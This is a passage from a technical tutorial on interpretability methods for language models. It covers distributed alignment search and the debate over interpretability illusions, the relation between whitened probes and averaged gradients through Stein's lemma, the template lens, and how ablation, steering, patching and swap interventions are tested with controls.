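The derivative in step 5 is of the training loss with respect to the rotation. DAS produces a subspace and an *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of exchanges after which the model gives the algorithm's answer. A probe learns from labels for what each text contains, whereas DAS learns from labels for what the model should do after an exchange. Both require the researcher to choose the concept in advance. DAS also requires her to choose $k$, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during training.

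Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a small network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting hidden values, and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the inputs (1, 1) give 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the first input of (0, 1) with a 1 should change the answer to "true". Copying only the first hidden value from (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the answer stays "false". Undoing the rotation, setting the first coordinate to 1 and rotating again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which correctly changes the answer to "true".

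They then trained a larger network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found subspaces for the two equality judgements with an accuracy of 1.00, while the best match with groups of individual neurons reached 0.73. In a similar network with random weights, DAS did no better than chance when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose when the layer was much wider than the input. So with enough dimensions to search, DAS can find a way to control even an untrained network.

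### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that intervening on a fitted subspace can change the output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. Their construction combines, at right angles, a *disconnected* direction, which varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and a *dormant* direction, which can affect the output but doesn't vary between the inputs. Exchanging activations between inputs along the sum of these directions turns a difference in the disconnected direction into a change in the dormant one, which then changes the output.

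Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden values:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The signal passes through $h_3$, while $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. With $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source, replacing the base's component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the source's changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that this direction represents $x$.

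Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", which the model predicts partly by tracking which name came first. They used DAS to fit one direction for that order in the residual stream after layer 8, and another inside that layer's MLP, the part that processes each position separately. A matrix maps the MLP's 3,072 hidden entries to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected. For the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if the three attention heads that copy the name could not read it. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the preference reversed.

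| What they exchanged | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Fitted direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and exchanging the whole activation slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, the direction passed both checks. It was also similar to the gradient of the difference in the heads' attention to the two names, which required no fitting. Their cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

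The MLP could in principle contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream and confirming its results by other means.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the test in the table's second row also rejects good directions. In the three-value network, they remove the disconnected part of the $h_3$ direction and calculate that an exchange then gives 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 only because they use the remaining vector at its reduced length. They state that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but the output is then 5 again. The same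 happens with the suspect direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The example therefore can't show whether the test works, and the dispute depends on the GPT-2 results.

There, Wu and colleagues point out that exchanging the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share such a task, so a component that moves the preference halfway is significant. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and such a direction may only produce the answer it was trained on. When they reran the names task, DAS reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups therefore agree on where the usable information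 is and disagree mainly about what the weaker MLP result means.

### Why a part can do more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output score and $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ the difference between the two activations. For small changes, exchanging the whole activation has the effect $g\cdot\Delta$, while exchanging one direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

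$$e(d) = (g\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

The effects of exchanging each direction in an orthogonal basis add up to the effect of exchanging the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. With $g = (3, -1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 1)$, exchanging the first coordinate has an effect of 3 and exchanging the second has an effect of −1, so exchanging both has an effect of 2.

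For a single pair of inputs, the effect is largest when $d$ lies halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$, where it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g\cdot\Delta + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right).$$

If $g$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles, exchanging the whole activation does nothing, but this direction still has an effect. Makelov and colleagues construct such a case, with $\Delta$ as the disconnected direction and $g$ as the dormant one. In the first two coordinates of their network, $\Delta = (4, 0)$ and $g = (0, 2)$, so the formula gives 4, which matches the rise from 1 to 5.

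The usual training loss for DAS rewards larger effects, so it favours such directions. On a film-review task in six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz fitted single directions just before the output. Exchanging one of these directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of exchanging the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation, though the latter figure shows that the activation does contain the information.

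### What happens without the restriction to rotations

DAS only rotates activations, so it assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. Some concepts may have curved representations, so a researcher might prefer a more flexible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, essentially any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always give different activations, and that every layer can produce every output.

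The reason resembles the earlier argument that a strong enough probe recovers everything in the text. If every input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can identify the input from its activation and assign it whatever values the algorithm requires. It can also send each combination of exchanged values to an activation that produces the right answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

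A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with the names task and tested them on held-out examples. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. On the two smallest models, which never learn the task, the maps were less accurate after full training than with random weights. On the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task at around step 3,000, a sufficiently complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

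## When a probe and an averaged gradient give the same direction

Under certain conditions, fitting a probe and averaging a gradient give the same direction. *Stein's lemma*, a theorem from probability theory, connects the two procedures.

### From an average gradient to a difference of means

Let $x$ be an activation, and suppose that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For any smooth function $g$ that doesn't grow too fast,

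$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)].$$

The left side is the average gradient of $g$. The right side contains no gradient, so a researcher can calculate it from the values of $g$ on ordinary activations.

In one dimension, the proof starts from the average slope, $\int g'(x)\,p(x)\,dx$, where $p$ is the probability density of $x$. Integration by parts turns this into $-\int g(x)\,p'(x)\,dx$, because the density vanishes far from the mean. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, $p'(x) = -(x-\mu)\,p(x)/\sigma^2$, so the average slope equals $\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]/\sigma^2$.

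Now let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model says the word $w$ next. Its average, $P(w)$, is how often the model says $w$ overall. Let $\mu_w = \mathbb{E}[g(x)\,x]/P(w)$, the mean activation on the occasions when the model says $w$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)] = \mathbb{E}[g(x)\,x] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)] = P(w)(\mu_w-\mu),$$

and the lemma becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = P(w)\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu).$$

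The factor $P(w)$ affects only the length. The direction is a difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance, a step called *whitening*. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to fit a probe, would find the same direction for separating the occasions when the model outputs $w$ from all others. Its usual formula compares the two groups' means and uses the covariance within the groups, but this also changes only the length.

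Yan and colleagues apply the lemma to the whole Jacobian lens. If activations were Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian would equal the least-squares matrix for predicting the final residual stream from the activation. Each token's J-lens vector would then contain the coefficients of a linear regression of that token's score on the activation.

### Two correlated coordinates

Suppose that activations have two coordinates with mean zero and covariance

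$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and that the later layers use only $x_1$. The higher it is, the more likely the model is to say "spider". The gradient then points along (1, 0) on every text.

A researcher who can't compute gradients might instead collect the activations on which the model says "spider". Their average $x_1$ is high. Because the coordinates are correlated, their average $x_2$ is also high, at 0.8 times the average of $x_1$. The difference of means therefore points along (1, 0.8), although $x_2$ has no effect on the output. Whitening corrects this:

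$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The probe and the averaged gradient also have the same length. Suppose the probability of "spider" is $\Phi(x_1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The model then outputs "spider" half the time, and $\mu_w$ is (0.564, 0.451). The formula gives 0.5 × (0.564, 0) = (0.282, 0), and 0.282 is also the average slope of $\Phi$. If the model instead outputs "spider" exactly when $x_1$ is positive, the whitened probe predicts its output every time, while the plain difference of means predicts it 91% of the time.

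Next, suppose that $x_2$ records how much a text says about webs, and that the researcher labels the texts by the sign of $x_2$. The difference of means now points along (0.8, 1), and whitening turns it into (0, 1). This probe recovers the label perfectly, yet moving an activation along it has no effect on the output. Comparing the probe with the model's answers might not reveal the problem, because the signs of the two coordinates agree on 80% of texts. Steering with the plain difference of means could mislead the researcher further, because a step of length 1 along it raises $x_1$ by 0.62. The output would then change, and the researcher might conclude that the model uses $x_2$.

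Whitening recovered the average gradient of the function that produced the labels (or of a smooth approximation, where the function jumps) equally well in both cases. That function was the model's output in the first case and the researcher's labelling rule in the second. The choice of label therefore matters as much as the choice of algorithm. A probe trained to predict what the model will say approximates the gradient of the model's output, but a probe trained on a property of the input, such as the truth of a statement, may not.

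### Good readings and good descriptions

Neuroscientists face a related problem when they fit classifiers to brain recordings and then interpret the weights. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a *filter*, the weights that best extract a signal, from a *pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0) because only the first channel contains the signal. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the heartbeat and so gives the second channel as much weight as the first. A surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut could therefore remove the wrong tissue.

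A filter $w$ has the pattern

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot x)}.$$

If $w$ is the whitened difference of means, multiplying it by $\Sigma$ cancels the $\Sigma^{-1}$ and leaves the plain difference. So the whitened probe is a filter, and the difference of means is its pattern. In simulations with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues found that patterns correlated at 0.96 or higher with the true distribution of the signal, while filters correlated at between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on how they regularised the classifier.

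A probe's weights and its pattern also differ in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, fitted on 25 tasks at three layers of two models. The median cosine similarity between weights and pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The patterns were almost identical to the differences of means, with a median cosine of 0.99, as expected from the algebra above. The low similarity between weights and patterns shows how little a probe's weights can reveal about how two groups of activations differ.

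However, a pattern isn't a reliable guide to what a model uses. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves, for a classifier with two features, that the pattern gives no importance to a feature that only helps to cancel noise. This is correct if the question is where the signal is. But if a model's later layers subtracted the second channel from the first before producing a word, changing the second channel would change the output, and the gradient would be (1, −1), like the filter.

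Gradients and differences of means also scale differently when units change. Doubling one coordinate of the activations and halving the later weights applied to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but doubles the difference of means in that coordinate and halves the gradient. The whitened difference also halves, because it divides the difference of means by the variance, which quadruples. Steering adds a vector to an activation, just as adding the difference of means to one group's average gives the other's, so it is not obvious that the best direction for reading a concept is also the best one to add.

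Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the two groups and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a strongly whitened direction, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. They used three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. To compare directions fairly, they steered with each at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

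The best reading directions had a $\lambda$ close to the average variance per dimension. Near this value, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering directions had a $\lambda$ 10 to 316 times the average variance, which made them much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for reading and steering.

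These results are consistent with Stein's lemma. The labels described the texts rather than the model's upcoming output, so the lemma gives no reason to expect the whitened directions to match the gradient of that output. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about steering with J-lens vectors, which come from the output.

### Where the assumptions fail

Activations are not Gaussian. Yan and colleagues give the general form of the identity, which for a smooth density $p$ is

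$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = -\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\nabla\log p(x)].$$

For a Gaussian, $\nabla\log p(x)$ equals $-\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, which gives Stein's lemma. For any other distribution, the lemma needs a correction, which can be large. Suppose a coordinate is close to −1 on half of all texts and close to 1 on the rest. The probability of "spider" is 0.1 near −1 and 0.9 near 1, and it changes only between those two regions. Hardly any texts fall there, so the average gradient is almost zero, while the right side of Stein's lemma gives 0.4. The value 0.4 is the better guide to a large intervention, because moving an activation from −1 to 1 raises the probability by 0.8, or 0.4 per unit.

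The second assumption is that the output depends only on $x$. In a transformer it also depends on the activations at other positions, which attention brings in later. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, $x_1$ belongs to an earlier position and the researcher probes only $x_2$. Whitening changes nothing, because $x_2$ is a single coordinate with variance 1. The probe's slope is 0.8 × 0.282 = 0.226, although $x_2$ has no effect on the output. Whitening can correct only for correlations among the coordinates that the researcher includes. A gradient avoids this problem because it measures the effect of changing one activation while the others at the same layer stay fixed.

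Another difference is that the derivation uses the probability of a word, while a J-lens vector comes from the gradient of its score. If a change affects only the score of $w$, the gradient of the probability is $g(1-g)$ times the gradient of the score, where $g$ is the probability of $w$. That factor is 0.25 when the probability is one half and about 0.0001 when it is one in ten thousand. Averaging the gradients of the probability therefore gives about 2,500 times as much weight to the first context, where the model is already inclined to say the word, while the Jacobian lens gives both contexts the same weight.

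Whitened probes and averaged gradients can both miss an effect that changes sign at random between contexts, as in the example from Ostrow and colleagues. The effect's positive and negative instances cancel in the averaged gradient. They also cancel in the covariance between the activation and the output, so a linear regression of the output on the activation would miss the effect too.

### The template lens

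Gurnee and colleagues used this connection to extend their method to words that take several tokens to write. Their *template lens* has a whitened probe for each of about 12,700 common words. They build the probe for a word $w$ as follows:

1. Ask Claude to write short passages that end just before $w$ would naturally come next. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain $w$.
2. Run the model on the passages and average the activations at the final position, which gives $\mu_w$ at each layer.
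3. Subtract the average for all words, $\mu$, and whiten the result:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu).$$

The labels are close to what the lemma requires because they indicate which word should come next, but they come from how Claude wrote the passages, not from the output of the model under study. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable but moves the probe back towards the plain difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, $\lambda = 0.1$ would give a direction of (1, 0.17) instead of (1, 0).

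The researchers read an activation by projecting it onto the templates, and they can add, remove or swap templates just as they can with J-lens vectors. On a prompt with the unspoken intermediate concept "photosynthesis", the Jacobian lens produced at best the fragment "phot", while the template lens ranked the whole word near the top. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Replacing the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", but swapping the two J-lens vectors that correspond to the names' first tokens did not.

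Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on 126 multi-step prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, counting how often the concept was among the top ten readings. They also swapped one concept for another in 112 cases and counted how often the answer changed to match. On both measures, the Jacobian lens did well for single-token words and much worse for words of several tokens, even when they averaged the scores of a word's tokens. The template lens did about equally well at every length.

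The single-token results test the mathematics better, because each single-token word has both a template vector and a J-lens vector. On this set, the template lens was slightly worse than the J-lens at reading concepts and modestly better at exchanging them. On an earlier set of 50 single-token concepts, it was better at reading and worse at exchanging. These differences are probably small compared with the uncertainty. The later set had only 53 single-token exchanges, so a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The lemma would lead us to expect similar success rates, but two lenses with quite different vectors can also perform equally well.

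Each word added to the template lens takes a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the words in advance. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses, includes a template lens for the open model Qwen3.6-27B with 13,174 entries, some of which are phrases, such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand".

Its readings are also less reliable in some ways. At the final layer, the model's next word was among the top ten templates only 67% of the time, even though the test included only words that had a template. A few words ranked high on many apparently unrelated texts, so Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the vocabulary.

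In early layers, the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer before the intermediate concept. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to both methods fitting a linear predictor of the model's output. The dependence on other positions may also contribute, because the template for "8" can include early signs that a number is expected while the facts that determine the number are still at earlier positions. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding causal measurements to the template lens would reduce the problem and bring the method closer to the Jacobian lens.

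## Tests that show a representation is causally used

To test whether a model uses a direction, a researcher changes the activation along that direction, runs the remaining layers and observes the output. The same test applies to directions from a probe, a lens or an averaged gradient.

### Five interventions

*Ablation* removes a direction from an activation, as in the earlier tests of probes. For a direction $v$ of any length, the formula is

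$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

To remove several directions, the researcher puts them in the columns of a matrix $V$ and calculates $h' = h - VV^{\dagger}h$. Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the *pseudoinverse* of $V$, and $V^{\dagger}h$ gives the coefficients for the combination of columns closest to $h$. Removing overlapping directions one at a time works less well, because each removal can bring back part of a direction removed earlier.

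*Steering* adds a direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The steering strength is set by $\alpha$, and a negative value pushes the activation away from the concept. Steering changes every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes only the component that each activation has along the direction.

*Activation patching* needs no direction, because it replaces a whole activation with one from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copy an activation from a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", into the run on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". If $D$ is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

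$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the patch fully restores the clean result. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the probability of the right answer, which can't fall below zero. In one of their experiments the corrupted prompt had already reduced that probability to 0.03, so a component that works against the right answer had almost no room to show its effect.

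A *coordinate swap* exchanges two concepts. Gurnee and colleagues put the J-lens vectors of a source word and a target word in the columns of $V$ and calculate

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$.

*Clamping* holds coordinates at the values $c_0$ that they had in an undisturbed run:

$$h' = h + V(c_0 - V^{\dagger}h).$$

Researchers clamp at every layer and position while they make some other change, so that the change can't affect the output through those coordinates.

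### A swap worked through

Suppose that the vector for "spider" is $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, the vector for "ant" is $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the activation is $h = (3.3, 0.4, 4)$. Only "ant" contributes to the second entry, so its coordinate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. It also contributes 0.3 to the first entry, which leaves 3 for "spider". The coordinates are therefore (3, 0.5), and exchanging them gives

$$h' = 0.5\,v_s + 3\,v_t + (0, 0, 4) = (2.3, 2.4, 4).$$

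The third entry stays at 4 because both vectors have a zero there. In a real model, the unchanged part spans all but two of the residual stream's thousands of dimensions.

The swap adds $2.5\,(v_t - v_s) = (-1, 2, 0)$ to the activation. It is therefore a form of steering whose strength depends on how much more strongly the activation represents one concept than the other. If the two coordinates were equal, the swap would change nothing.

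A concept's lens reading can differ from its coordinate when its vector overlaps with another concept's. Before the swap, "ant" has a coordinate of only 0.5 but a reading $v_t \cdot h$ of 2.3, because its vector overlaps with the one for "spider", whose reading is 3.3. The swap exchanges the two readings. Ablating "spider" would instead change $h$ to (0, 0.4, 4) and reduce the reading for "ant" to 0.32, so removing one concept can also remove much of another.

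A swap can also change the reading for a third concept, even when it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, the reading for a word with the vector (0, 1, 0) would go from 0.4 to 2.4.

### What an intervention can establish

An intervention might show that a direction is sufficient to change some behaviour or necessary for it. Neither result establishes that the direction represents the named concept rather than something correlated with it, or that the model uses the direction without intervention.

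In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Suppose a model needs both components A and B to give the right answer. Restoring A alone does not bring back the right answer, but corrupting A alone is enough to lose it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings back the right answer, but corrupting A alone does not change it. A researcher who runs only one of the experiments can therefore miss a component that matters.

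Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested a single direction in several of these ways. They gave the open model Qwen3-4B a text maze in which a wind carries the player onto a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. In some episodes, the text announced the destination three moves ahead. They took the difference between the average activations for good and bad outcomes as the direction, and tested it on mazes they had not used to choose it.

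They first added the direction to episodes without an announcement, in the amount that an announcement normally produces. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves. Adding any of eight other directions of the same length, at right angles to it, changed at most 1%. The direction can therefore influence behaviour.

However, the model's normal response to an announcement hardly depended on the direction. Real announcements changed far more moves, about 41% for bad outcomes and 24% for good ones. Removing the direction changed 8.2% of individual moves but reduced the difference between the model's behaviour after good and bad announcements only from 0.313 to 0.303. Removing outcome directions at three layers reduced a related measure by 2%. The same removal reduced it by 19% after the researchers had trained the model on the maze by reinforcement learning, so the test could detect stronger dependence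 when it was present.

The direction largely tracked the earlier announcement rather than the outcome itself. In replayed episodes, Li and colleagues replaced the announcement with the opposite one and left the rest of the text unchanged. One turn after the wind, the direction no longer separated good outcomes from bad ones, and on average it slightly reversed them. Replacing the report of where the player had landed reduced the separation by only 18%. A researcher who had only steered with the direction might have concluded that it represented good and bad outcomes.

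### Ruling out other explanations

The table lists common reasons why an intervention can mislead, with a control for each.

| Other explanation | Control | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The edit damages the model in general | Random directions of equal size, and another concept from the same category | Only the chosen concept gives the predicted change |
| The concept's vector contains part of the answer | Swap the answer directly and compare the depths at which the two swaps work | The concept swap works earlier |
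| Later layers derive the concept again | Clamp the concept's coordinates | How much of the effect remains |
| Later layers compensate for an ablation | Measure how their contributions change | Whether they restore what the ablation removed |
| The edit takes the activation outside its normal range | Try a range of strengths, including natural ones | An effect at strengths that occur in ordinary text |
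| The examples are unusually favourable | Test held-out prompts and state the success rate | A similar effect on prompts that played no part in the design |

Random directions are a fair comparison only if the edits are equally large. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the size of an edit as

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert h'-h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

which is 0.43 for the worked swap. When the study steered the small open model Qwen 3.5-2B between Chinese and English, random vectors of matched length did not change the output language.

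Even a random direction of equal size is a weak control, because it mostly misses the features that the model needs for its task, as the example from Kumar and colleagues showed. Swapping in another concept from the same category is a stricter test. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from "8" to "6", replacing it with "crab" should change the answer to "10". General damage might stop the model from answering "8", but it would be unlikely to produce the right number of legs for each new animal.

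### Edits outside the normal range

A large edit to a model's activations can put it into a state that no text would produce, and its behavior in that state is weak evidence about its usual computation. Setting an activation to zero has this problem by construction, according to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models. Heimersheim and Nanda think it is slightly more principled to replace an activation with its average, but they generally recommend using its value from another prompt.

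Zhang and Nanda found signs of such a disruption in GPT-2 Small, where random noise affected more than the information they wanted to remove. They looked at the attention heads that copy the missing name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. On normal prompts, these heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers exchanged one name for the other, the heads behaved normally, with the names' roles reversed. When they added random noise to the name instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the outputs of an earlier group of heads then recovered only 0.49 of the original score difference, compared with 1.04 after the name exchange.

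The strength of the steering push also matters. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a large push can simply force the model to output one answer token, whatever that token means in the prompt. Suppose "A" means "cooperate" in half of the prompts and "defect" in the rest. A push that always makes the model say "A" would have no average effect on cooperation, so a researcher might conclude that the direction does nothing. Testing several strengths and looking at the answer letters separately would reveal the problem.

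### An answer hidden in the concept

The J-lens vector for "ant" might contain a little of the direction for "6". Replacing "spider" with "ant" would then push the model towards "6" without it first retrieving the number of legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping an intermediate concept works only through a hidden answer. They compared concept swaps with answer swaps at different ranges of layers. If the concept swap worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should begin to work at the same depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% in depth. The comparison covers only trials in which the swaps succeeded, so it does not show why others failed.

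*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, considers whether a model could name the capital of the country that makes champagne without first identifying the country. The model might represent a general "Frenchness", which gives "Paris" when combined with "capital city" and "France" when combined with "country". Swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should then work about equally well. The review considers this explanation unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because the concept swaps were much more effective in the middle layers. In its tests on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, however, swapping the answer consistently worked better, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The comparison therefore needs to be repeated for each new model and set of questions.

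The layers at which steering works can also support the claim that a model computes things in a particular order. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), steering with vectors for one computed quantity worked in intermediate layers, while steering with vectors for another began to work in later layers. Separate causal tests had located the two quantities in those same regions.

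A more direct check is to steer with the unembedding rows of the answer letters. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) steered 11 models on a task with 17 disease categories. The category directions were almost at right angles to those rows, and adding the rows did not reproduce the directions' effect.

### Later layers that respond to the edit

An edit can affect the output by a different route from the one the researcher expected. Gurnee and colleagues split probes for unspoken intermediate concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. Swapping only the remainder still changed the answer to match the new concept in 28% of trials. The remainder might act on the answer directly, or later layers might use it to derive the concept again and put it into the J-space. When the researchers clamped the concept's J-space coordinates, the success rate fell to 6%, so most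 of the effect had passed through those coordinates.

Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model recalls facts, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer's score. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Later MLP layers, which often lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

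The Hydra effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Suppose a layer adds 10 to an answer's score. If later layers make up 70% of the loss when that layer is removed, the final score falls by only 3. The 10 is the layer's *direct effect*, which researchers can isolate by holding all later layers at their original outputs. The 3 is its *total effect*, which an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect is not always the better guide, because it leaves out anything the layer contributes through later layers.

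A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use what was ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda point out, however, that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice. McGrath and colleagues removed the outputs of whole layers, so their experiments do not show whether models compensate in the same way for the loss of a single feature.

Layers partly correct each other even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

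Using the Jacobian of the next layer, Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. This might explain why steering sometimes needs strengths far above those in ordinary text, although they did not test this. It also means that a concept may be readable after one layer only because the next layer has not yet removed it. A researcher can check this by reading and intervening at several layers.

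An ablation can also fail because the direction is slightly wrong. Suppose the model represents a concept along (1, 0), the activation is (5, 0), and the J-lens gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). Ablating that direction leaves (1.8, −2.4), so more than a third of the concept remains and the edit has added an unrelated component. Subtracting more of the direction until the concept disappears gives (0, −3.75), which has an even larger unrelated component. According to the review of Gurnee and colleagues' paper, this is a reason to expect errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for readings.

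### Prompts and success rates

The results of a patching experiment apply only to the kinds of prompt it includes, and they show only what differs between the two prompts. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" can reveal where a model handles the person's identity. It will not reveal components that work the same way for both people, such as those that determine that the answer should be a country.

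A researcher who can try many prompts, layers and strengths can easily find striking examples. Li and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the layer and token position on one set of mazes and reporting results on another. Xun guarded against it by fixing the decision rules in advance. A report of a success rate should also give the sample size. The J-lens swap redirected Sonnet 4.5's answer on 70% of Gurnee and colleagues' 50 two-step prompts, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

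### The circularity objection

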